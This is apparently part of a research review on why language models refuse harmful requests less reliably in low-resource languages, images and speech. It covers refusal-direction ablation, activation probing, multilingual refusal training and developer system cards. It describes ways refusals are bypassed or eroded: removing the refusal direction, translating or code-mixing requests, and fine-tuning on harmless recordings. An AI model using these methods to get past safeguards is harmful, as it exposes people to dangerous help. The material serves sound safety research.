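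Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' test. In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated it with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first row of this table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the unaltered model complied with. The other rows give the percentage after Ivanova removed the direction found in one language:

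| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| From English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| From Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| From Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| From Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The transfer is lopsided. The English direction affects every language, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English. High figures in the Bashkir and Tajik columns mean little, because the model already complied with nearly everything in those languages. To allow for this, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

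effect = (rate after − rate before) / (100 − rate before)

The Belarusian direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9 to 89.5 percent, which is 1.6 of a possible 12.1 points, an effect of 0.13. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, and the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir.

Ivanova's conclusion that directions from badly aligned languages don't reliably change refusal in any language is too strong for Tajik. By the same formula, the Tajik direction has an effect of 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian. It works, but less well than the directions from English and Belarusian.

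The method may produce much of this asymmetry. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests contains a refusal signal only if the model refuses the harmful requests, or comes close to refusing them. In a language where the model complies with nine out of ten harmful requests, the difference may mostly reflect the requests' subject matter. A weak Bashkir direction therefore doesn't show that the model has no way to refuse in Bashkir. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik, so the refusal mechanism was present in both languages but the requests weren't triggering it.

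Separation between harmful and harmless requests tracked compliance better in Ivanova's results than in Wang and colleagues'. The silhouette score was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. But Ivanova measured all of these scores at a single layer, and the Bashkir direction matched the English one best several layers later, so measuring at the layer that suits English can miss a signal that appears elsewhere. Some of the weak separation may also come from the translations, which Ivanova checked through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not as a native speaker of any of the three languages.

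### Requests that differ only in the harm

A high score for separating harmful requests from harmless ones may overstate how well a model detects harm. Both Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues took the harmful requests from English safety tests and the harmless ones from a general collection of English instructions, so the two groups also differ in subject and style. The model's activations could separate the groups by those differences alone.

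In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made this shortcut harder to use. For each of 385 harmful requests, they wrote a harmless one with the same sentence structure and about the same length, changing only the harmful phrase. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group became a request for one encouraging peace toward it. They translated the pairs into 17 languages and sorted the 18 languages, counting the original, into four tiers by the amount of training text. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which was built for multilingual use.

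Llama's compliance with plain translations of harmful requests rose from about 8 percent in the top language tier to over 70 percent in the two lowest. In the third tier, which includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations, even where the models usually complied with the harmful ones. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the activations reflect the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues found the same pattern.

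In the lowest tier, the signal itself broke down. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the late layers of all three models. The main refusal direction also barely separated the matched pairs in this tier. Pushing harder along a direction can't help if harmful and harmless requests lie at the same point on it.

This conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' result for Yoruba, where harmful requests still scored clearly higher. The matched pairs could explain the difference, because they remove clues from subject and style. The choice of layers could also explain it, since Aziz and colleagues measured in the middle of the models and Ifebi and colleagues saw the signal fade toward the end. Running the matched pairs through both methods at the same layers would show which explanation is right.

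Besides translating the requests, Ifebi and colleagues mixed languages, changed the script or translated back and forth. The success of these three methods didn't always follow the languages' resource tiers, so a shortage of training text in a language isn't the only thing that can keep a request from triggering a refusal. The study's success rates also count any answer that isn't a refusal. Automatic checks on language and length removed few answers, but a vague or useless answer in fluent Yoruba would have passed them.

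### Not registering harm, or not acting on it

The best evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it comes from Sarvam-30B, a larger open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that the model's harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel in its middle layers. The average cosine similarity between these directions was about 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

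The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, however, where the harmful and harmless averages were 22 to 25 units apart, compared with 37 in English. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harmfulness direction at every step while the model wrote, it refused 65 percent of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered. It also refused 4 percent of the harmless ones. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount produced refusals on only about 13 percent of the harmful requests, so the effect depended on the direction.

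Kompella and Mahajan also suggest where the signal may get lost. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In the middle of the model, harmful requests in English and in the Indian languages activated many of the same experts. By the last layer, the overlap fell to chance level. A harm signal that all the languages share may therefore pass through different experts in each language before it affects the answer, and English refusal training may have shaped only some of those experts. They found the same loss of overlap in Qwen3-30B, which complied with 28 percent of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7 percent in English.

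The studies suggest that a model detects harm but fails to refuse in languages it handles reasonably well, and fails to detect harm in languages it barely understands. The boundary between these failures isn't sharp. Aziz and colleagues count a harm signal too weak to trigger a refusal as a failure to act, while Wang and colleagues would call it poor separation. A more useful test is whether a small correction restores refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests. It mostly did for Gemma in all six low-resource languages, but not for Qwen in Yoruba.

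Which failure occurs depends on the model as well as the language. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma refused 86 percent of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen, a model of similar size, refused 23 percent. Gemma's training evidently helped its refusals carry over to Swahili better than Qwen's did, but the internal measurements can't show which part of the training was responsible.

These findings add detail to the 2023 theory of mismatched generalization, which suggests that refusal training covers less than the model's full abilities. In these models, the refusal mechanism extends to nearly every language tested, since the English direction can cause refusals even in Tajik, but the signal that should trigger it does not extend as far. As a model gets better at a language, its failures should shift from not detecting harm to detecting it without refusing. A small amount of data in that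 language can often correct the second kind of failure.

That would be encouraging for models as fluent in Yoruba as Claude Fable 5.2, but it is an extrapolation. The method requires access to a model's activations, so these researchers used open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Those models handled the lowest-resource languages poorly. Larger models may separate harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly in every language, or their developers may have closed the gap through training.

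### Images and speech

Images also shift a model's activations, and researchers have found shifts in both directions. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that adding an image moves activations toward those of safe requests, so the model treats the request as less risky than it is. This resembles the low scores that harmful requests receive in Khmer or Sinhala.

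D'Incà and colleagues found the opposite shift in 2026. The activations for any picture, safe or not, already pointed partly toward refusal. They steered three image models with refusal directions taken from text alone while the models captioned safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so a direction learned from text does carry over to images. But it also caused many refusals of safe pictures, up to 96.4 percent at one layer of Gemma 3.

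To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues measured the average activation for pictures of random colors, which have no meaning, and subtracted it. The safe and unsafe pictures then separated much better along the text direction. Aziz and colleagues did something similar for languages. In both cases, the activations contained the information but started from a different baseline.

The two opposite shifts fit the mixed results for blank pictures, which made some models refuse more and others less. However, Zhang and colleagues found that one of their models refused more often when told that a picture was attached, even though none was. At least part of the shift can therefore come from the model's response to the mention of a picture rather than from the picture's own activations.

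*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* looked for the neurons behind refusals in ten vision-language models. On average, 88 neurons per model, fewer than one in 10,000, had a large effect on refusals of typed requests. Holding them at their usual values for safe requests lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with pictures that show harmful content, as opposed to harmful writing, found at most nine neurons per model, and suppressing them had no consistent effect. Refusal of such pictures seems to depend on activity spread across many more neurons.

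A model can apparently use the refusals it learned from text when it reads a harmful request written in a picture. With the same neutral typed instruction, InternVL3.5-8B refused 89 percent of harmful requests written in pictures and 58 percent of pictures that showed the harmful subject. For GLM-4.1V, the figures were 62 and 10 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because a picture may leave more doubt than a sentence about what the user wants. But it helps explain why several recent models refuse requests written in images about as often as typed ones, and why that result isn't good evidence that they are as safe with photographs.

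None of these measurements covers audio. Speech could shift a model's activations much as pictures do. If the shift were much larger in LLaMA-Omni than in Qwen2-Audio, that would explain why LLaMA-Omni gave harmful help on 59 percent of spoken requests and Qwen2-Audio on 7 percent. Refusal rates alone can't test this idea, because they don't distinguish a model that fails to detect the harm in a recording from one that detects it and answers anyway.

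## Training experiments: what restores refusals in a new channel and what erodes them

To find out which kind of training would make a model refuse a harmful request in Khmer, researchers train copies of the same model on different data and test each copy on the same requests. Measurements inside a model can suggest why it answers such a request, but they can't show which training would make it refuse. Most of the training experiments try to restore refusals in new languages. A few show that further training on harmless material can weaken refusals a model already has.

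### English only, or twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether refusals taught in English carry over to other European languages. They used preference training, which takes two answers to the same request and makes the one marked as better more likely relative to the other. In their dataset, RefusEU, every request is harmful, the better answer refuses, and the worse answer complies.

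They started from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other people had removed the refusal direction. Both models gave harmful answers to well over half of the test requests, so the team could credit any improvement to the new training. Each language had 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests. The lower-resource group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. These are the average percentages of harmful answers:

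| Training data | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Eleven languages, no English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English-only training removed most of the failures at both model sizes. In the 70B model, the failure rate in lower-resource languages fell from 69 to 9 percent. After this training, it still gave harmful answers to 13.5 percent of the Slovak requests and 19.8 percent of the Slovenian ones, compared with 0.05 percent of the English ones. Training in all twelve languages cut the Slovenian rate to 1.5 percent.

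Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the twelve-language set gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but their figures show this only for the 70B model. The 8B model had a slightly lower rate across all the languages when trained on English alone, at 2.5 percent compared with 3.5 percent for the twelve-language set. But English-only training also reduced the share of its answers in the user's language by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

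The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large as the English one, so some of its advantage in the 70B model may come from the number of examples. To compare languages at equal size, the team trained copies of the 8B model on one language each. The copy trained only on Latvian gave harmful answers to 35 percent of the English requests and 8.1 percent of the Latvian ones. The copy trained only on English did better even in Latvian, giving harmful answers to 6.2 percent of those requests. Ivanova's refusal directions showed a similar asymmetry.

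Twelve-language training barely changed general knowledge, lowering the average Global-MMLU score by about 0.3 points in the 8B model and 0.2 in the 70B. The grammar of the models' answers worsened more, especially in lower-resource languages.

### Building training examples from templates

Extending this kind of training to dozens of languages requires many harmful requests in each language. Developers can't easily produce them by machine translation, because language models often refuse to translate them. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this problem by having a model replace the harmful words with labeled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance, and translate the harmless sentence that remains. The model then fills in the blanks in the new language.

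One template can produce both a request that the model should refuse and a nearly identical one that it should answer. In some versions, the template's blanks contain local organizations, events or groups, which plain translation would miss. Other models check the results. This process turned 2,500 English requests into well over a million prompts in 44 languages.

The researchers trained four open models in two stages. The models first learned from example answers, mixed with a large amount of general instruction data, and then had preference training on answers they had written themselves. The test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a different collection, in 60 languages. These are the percentages of harmful answers for three of the models:

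| Model | English, before | English, after | All languages, before | All languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 5.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 0.2 | 15.9 | 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 21.5 | 2.9 |

Olmo had almost no failures in English and many in other languages, and training cut that gap from about 20 points to less than 3. Two other model judges graded a sample of the Apertus and Llama answers and also found large improvements, of 7 to 17 points. But one judge rated Apertus before training as slightly safer in translation than in English, so the improvement is more certain than the size of its initial gap.

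Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from training. After training, these three models gave harmful answers to between 2.1 and 3.3 percent of requests in those languages, at most 1.2 percentage points more than in the languages they were trained on. Similarity to a training language can't fully explain this, because Apertus's rate also fell in Basque, from 13.7 to 1.7 percent, and Basque has no living relative.

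Training worked less well in some languages than the averages suggest. In Zulu, which was not a training language, Apertus improved only from 12.4 to 9.7 percent. In Amharic, which was one, Olmo got worse, going from 5.8 to 23.1 percent. Perhaps Olmo learned to write usable Amharic faster than it learned to refuse in it, which would fit mismatched generalization, but the experiment didn't test this.

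### Training only part of the network

Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network, which risks damaging the model's other abilities. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parts responsible for refusals and train only those. They looked for neurons that contribute strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones. They then linked neurons in neighboring layers if both tended to be active on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other. They call these links safety pathways.

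Some pathways appeared both in English and in other languages. When the researchers set these to their usual values for harmless requests, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to translated AdvBench requests rose from 31 to 53 percent. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways had no effect.

For the repair, they trained only the weights in the English pathways, less than 1 percent of the model, on refusals in English and in translation. The table compares this with training other parts of the network. It gives the percentage of harmful answers on MultiJail, averaged over twelve languages:

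| Weights trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 31.9 |
| Random pathways, same number | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Whole network | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Safety pathways | 2.5 | 5.0 |

In Gemma, nearly all the improvement came from the choice of which weights to train. In Llama, training random pathways achieved 23 of the 27 points of improvement, so most of the gain came from the training data. LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training small add-on matrices, did as well as training the safety pathways on Gemma and almost as well on Llama. Miao and colleagues also report a large improvement for Qwen3-8B, but they give two very different starting rates, 28 and 15 percent, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

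The starting rates also depend heavily on the judge. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that the original Llama gave harmful answers to 32 percent of MultiJail requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* used a different judge and reported a rate of about 3 percent for the same model. The two tests covered slightly different languages, but that can't account for a tenfold difference. Readers can compare rates before and after training within either paper, but not across the two.

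To test transfer, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. The average rate on MultiJail across five held-out languages still fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent. It fell from 10.2 to 1.9 percent in Korean, but only from 13.0 to 7.3 percent in Bengali.

They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless English questions that sound dangerous. Refusals fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent in Gemma and from 6.4 to 4.0 percent in Llama, but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent in Qwen3-8B. In other languages, they counted refusals only on general-knowledge exam questions, which give a model little reason to refuse. All three models refused fewer than 1 percent of these.

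Training only a small part of the network may do more to protect other abilities than to improve safety. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained only the neurons that six languages share, about 0.1 percent of those they examined. After this training, 7.5 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were harmful, compared with 5.5 percent after unrestricted LoRA training on the same data. But unrestricted training lowered the model's score on multilingual math problems from 56 to 44 percent, while the restricted version scored 58 percent.

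### Apparent transfer to African languages

These results might suggest that English refusals are already most of the way to working in other languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for signs of this in existing models, without training them. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, then did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. To compare the two, they calculated how much of the English difference each language retained:

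retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Suppose the English difference is (4, 0), as in the earlier two-number example, and the Twi difference is (0.3, 2). The retained share is 1.2 / 16, or 7.5 percent. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests in Twi, but the difference is almost entirely in the second number, which has no effect on refusal.

Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 12 model-language pairs retained less than 10 percent, and six of those shares were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 percent, while the Swahili share was slightly negative in Mistral and Qwen2.5. English refusal training can therefore seem to cover a language in one model and have almost no effect on it in another. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture made little difference.

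The method may understate the connection for the same reason as with Bashkir, because these models had only about a 1 percent chance of starting a standard refusal. They also produced a lot of garbled text, especially in Amharic. Refusals can still be taught where the share is low. Template training cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 15.3 to 3.6 percent in Amharic, and from 8.7 to 3.6 percent in Hausa, which wasn't in the training data.

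### Harmless recordings that weaken refusals

A company that adapts a speech model to its own customers would normally train it further on recordings of ordinary questions. Roh and colleagues did this with Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, then tested them on spoken AdvBench requests. They chose the training recordings either at random or by how closely they resembled harmful requests in wording or sound. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training on one set of harmless spoken questions, with ranges because the team varied how much of the set they used:

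| Model | Before | Random recordings | Similar recordings, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9–24.6 | 32.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 2.9–32.7 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2–12.3 | 37.7 |

The 87 percent figure comes from training Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the recordings whose words were closest to harmful requests. Few companies would choose those recordings by accident, so the randomly selected recordings are a better guide to ordinary use. Training on them still made the models less safe in eight of nine runs, but the size of the effect was erratic. Kimi-Audio became slightly safer after training on half of the recordings and much less safe after training on three-quarters.

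The training left the audio encoders unchanged, so the damage must have happened in the language models behind them. The refusal signal weakened in the late layers of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but stopped refusing. An unchanged encoder means that the language model received the same information, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the model recognized the harm. The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also unreliable, because the team computed it by comparing the requests the original model had refused with the only one it had answered.

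The team then trained two of the models on transcripts of the selected recordings instead of the audio. Audio Flamingo 3 became safer with the transcripts, at 2.1 percent, and less safe with the audio, at 20.2 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe with both, more so with the transcripts. All the test requests were spoken, so these experiments don't show whether refusals of typed requests weakened too.

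Choosing the recordings whose words least resembled harmful requests kept Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio below their original AdvBench rates, but it didn't fully protect Qwen2.5-Omni. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the rates for all three models close to zero. It may also make them refuse harmless requests, since a similar instruction made the models in Feng and colleagues' test refuse nearly half of harmless spoken requests.

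### Does image training weaken typed refusals?

An old failure has fully returned only if the model is worse at refusing typed requests after image training than before. The closest test is still Pantazopoulos and colleagues' 2024 comparison of image models with the text-only models they were built from, but they attached blank images to the requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Downer and colleagues also saw many failures on typed requests, but they didn't test the underlying language models, which may have been just as weak before image training.

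Training a model on images could plausibly weaken its refusals, because the training examples are mostly questions it should answer. Roh and colleagues cite research that attributes the loss of safety mainly to the habit of compliance this creates. Without a comparison of responses to text-only prompts before and after image training, the effect on refusals of typed requests is suspected but not well measured.

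Further training can also repair refusals of requests that involve pictures. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse much less often when asked to locate something in a picture than when asked a question about the picture. Training that included harmless examples with the model's own answers improved refusals in both tasks. The improvement carried over to a type of safety problem outside the training data, with limited over-refusal.

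### What a repair costs

A repair can start from very little data. The 2,889 English pairs in RefusEU were enough to restore most refusals in twelve languages, and Aziz and colleagues' correction used 64 examples per language without retraining. The template method started from 2,000 English training requests. It expanded them into about 208,000 examples of refusals and 201,000 of harmless requests with useful answers, which the researchers mixed with 1.85 million general examples. Most of the work is therefore in computing and checking, not in finding people to write harmful requests in 44 languages.

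Harmless requests are the harder part. The template researchers tested over-refusal with the harmless versions of their HarmBench requests. These are the average percentages that the same three models refused across all languages:

| Model | Before | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

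The first stage made all three models refuse more harmless requests, and the second undid some or all of the increase. The fourth model, a newer version of Apertus, refused 23.2 percent of harmless requests at the start, and the rate fell at both stages, to 6.0 percent. For the older Apertus, 91 percent of the preference pairs in the second stage were about harmless requests. Some of the extra refusals may be reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels in a sample.

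Olmo's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3 to 45.1 percent in Swahili but stayed at about 10 percent in English, so an English test would have missed the problem. The XSTest results for safety pathways therefore give little information about over-refusal in the languages the method is meant to repair.

RefusEU's training pairs include no harmless requests, and its main results don't cover over-refusal. When the template researchers tested a RefusEU-trained Llama model on MultiJail, it gave almost no harmful answers in any language, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't contain. The training may transfer very well to new languages, or the model may now refuse harmless requests too.

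Training can weaken a model's other abilities without lowering its general-knowledge score. After template training, Apertus's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test in English, did not change, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 63 to 51 percent. Llama's mathematics score fell from 84 to 69 percent. The researchers suspect that the general examples in their training mix partly caused these drops. If so, developers might avoid much of the loss by including refusals in other languages in their own post-training, with better general data.

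## What developers reported at launch and how fast they repaired failures

Companies that release a new model often publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and which safeguards they added. Developers can test early versions, switch off their classifiers and record what they changed, while outside researchers can usually test only the finished product. System cards are therefore the best evidence of how quickly developers repair failures in a new channel, but developers choose the tests and decide which results to publish.

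A developer can repair a failure by training the model to refuse, adding standing instructions to the product, or putting a safety classifier around the model. Only training changes the model itself. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser safeguards on Mythos in some high-risk fields. Because both have the same weights, Mythos could still answer a request that Fable's classifiers block.

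### Image input before its release in 2023

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, finished training in 2022, but most people could not use it until autumn 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), early access began in March 2023. Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for blind people, started with about 200 testers and had 16,000 by September. More than a thousand other people tried the model over three months. OpenAI published the card on September 25, 2023, so the company had at least six months to find failures through outside use.

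OpenAI turned a large set of text jailbreaks into screenshots and tried them on the model to see whether images reopened known failures. The company had been searching typed prompts for signs of a jailbreak, a method that finds nothing in an image. The card shows an early version's answer to one screenshot beside the launch version's. OpenAI reports significant progress in refusing forbidden requests and credits general safety work, new training data and safeguards around the model.

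To make the new training data, OpenAI took harmful requests it already had as text, used GPT-4 to pick out the most harmful phrases in each one, and replaced those phrases with pictures from the web. For example, a photograph of a knife might replace a word about killing. People then removed the examples that no longer made sense. After this training, the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit advice.

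OpenAI also added a classifier step. A text-recognition tool reads any writing in an uploaded picture, and the company's moderation system scores that text as if the user had typed it. Together, the model and this system met OpenAI's internal target of refusing 100 percent of a set of screenshots. OpenAI describes them as screenshots of a "text refusal dataset", which suggests they showed plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

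The two repairs deal with different attacks. A text-recognition tool can't read a photograph of a knife, so only the model can catch a request that uses photographs in place of words. A request written inside an image has to get past both the model and the classifier. The 97.2 percent figure probably reflects performance on photographs more than on writing, since the new training data contained photographs. The 100 percent figure covers writing, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. If the model refused 90 percent of the screenshots and the classifier caught the rest, the combined rate would still be 100 percent.

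Neither figure can be used to calculate a channel gap, because there is no rate for the same requests typed as text. The 100 percent figure is also hard to interpret without the number of screenshots tested. If OpenAI tested 300 and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

The card addresses whether adding pictures weakens refusals of typed requests, which outside researchers have barely measured. OpenAI says its internal tests found GPT-4V as good at refusing text requests as the language model it was based on. That is the right comparison, but the company gives no scores.

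Some failures were still unfixed at launch. GPT-4V usually refused to write about a well-known hate group if the user named it. If the user showed it a picture of certain hate figures or groups without naming them, it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising them. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases but not all. Text recognition doesn't help here, because the model has to identify what the symbol or face stands for.

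### Image tests from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-4o came out in 2024, OpenAI reported no risks from images beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. It later introduced a set of image tests with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and has reused them since. Each test request combines text and an image, and the score is the share of safe answers.

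Scores for four models appear in Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*. Wizwand is a site that collects benchmark results, so these figures are second-hand, but they seem to come from the same series of tests. They are percentages of safe answers. GPT-4o is the oldest of the four, and o3 is a reasoning model that came out shortly before GPT-5:

| Category | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
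|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 98.6 | 96.8 |

Unsafe answers about illicit content fell from 5.4 percent for GPT-4o to between 1.2 and 1.4 percent for the two GPT-5 models. For requests involving hate, the rate rose from 1.1 percent for GPT-4o to 6.5 percent for o3, and the thinking version of GPT-5 did better than o3 but still worse than GPT-4o. A developer can evidently improve image safety on average while one category gets worse.

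In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra generally did better on the image tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported another drop in the hate score, though this one was not statistically significant. OpenAI now runs its main safety tests without the classifiers that helped GPT-4V reach 100 percent, so the recent scores are better evidence about the model's own refusals.

Besides the regression tests on older jailbreaks described earlier, OpenAI uses attacker programs that read the model's replies and change their approach over several messages. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. This standard is strict because even a small chance of failure adds up over many attempts. OpenAI groups these tests by subject, such as biology or cyberattacks, rather than by type of input, so they don't show whether images still make jailbreaks easier.

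Pictures can also make models refuse harmless requests. Early in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many of them. It traced the problem to prompts with images and reduced it with further training before the release in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out the same month. Anthropic reported that Sonnet refused 0.41 percent of harmless requests, yet its over-refusal rose sharply in Zhang and colleagues' blank-picture test. The questions in the two tests were very different, and Sonnet's training may have differed from Opus's. Still, the Opus report doesn't show that Anthropic had solved the problem for all its models.

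### Spoken requests to GPT-4o

Voice was better protected against jailbreaks at launch than images had been. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. They started with unfinished versions in early March 2024 and ended in late June with the voice mode in ChatGPT's phone app. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had taught the model in text carried over to audio.

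GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers differed by only two points between text and audio, as described earlier. In the same test, it refused 19 percent of harmless requests in text and 18 percent in audio, so the small gap didn't come from refusing spoken requests more readily. OpenAI also tested the model with 27 English voices from speakers in a wide range of countries and found no overall difference in how it refused or complied.

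OpenAI had to repair failures that don't occur with typed text, such as identifying a stranger from a recording of their voice. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a voice 83 percent of the time, and the released version did so 98 percent of the time. The share of acceptable requests it answered, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 70 to 83 percent, so the improvement in refusals didn't come from refusing everything about voices. If the early version dates from the start of the red teaming, OpenAI made this repair in about five months.

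The same card reports a weakness that OpenAI had not repaired. Testers saw the model become less safe when the recording was poor or had background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no rates. It lists the problem among those for which safeguards were still at an early stage.

Classifiers covered part of the risk, but OpenAI ran them on transcripts, and noise and echoes also make transcription harder. A poor recording could therefore weaken both the model's refusals and the classifiers.

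### GPT-Live, two years later

GPT-Live replaced the older models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026. It listens and speaks at the same time, so it can handle pauses and interruptions without waiting for the user to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares it with the older models on two sets of spoken requests. One set comes from real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI wrote difficult cases from its own safety policies and turned them into synthetic speech. A score of 1 is perfect:

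| Category | Real, older model | Real, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, older model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

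The largest gain on real requests was for illicit behavior, the category closest to most jailbreak tests. The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, improved even more in that category, from 0.60 to 0.94.

GPT-4o scored 0.93 in audio in 2024, while the older models scored between 0.60 and 0.74 on illicit requests in 2026. The lower scores do not show that voice had become much less safe, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that the older models were handling badly. Such tests are good at finding failures, but they give the older models lower scores than an ordinary sample would, which exaggerates the improvement in newer models. The comparison does show that the 2024 tests, which were converted from text, were too easy to reveal some of the problems that real users ran into.

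OpenAI says the drop in the emotional reliance score on real requests, from 0.88 to 0.82, was not statistically significant. If the scores are shares of safe answers, a drop of that size would normally be significant with more than about 270 requests, so this category probably had fewer. The rise from 0.74 to 0.97 for illicit behavior is large enough to be convincing even with 100 requests.

OpenAI didn't publish scores for the same requests in typed form, so the tests can't show whether speech is still less safe than text. It's also unclear whether the model received audio or a transcript in the tests that used real conversations. OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated a response and graded it. If the model worked from the transcript, these tests would miss any effect of the speaker's voice or the background noise.

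GPT-Live is a hybrid that passes harder work to OpenAI's other models, whose refusal training then determines how safe the result is. OpenAI ran the tests with this delegation switched on, as it is for users, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the voice model or from the models it delegates to. Suppose GPT-Live delegated half of the illicit requests to a model that answered 99 percent of them safely, and answered 95 percent of the rest safely itself. The combined score would be 0.97, the same as for a voice model that delegated none of the requests and answered 97 percent of them safely.

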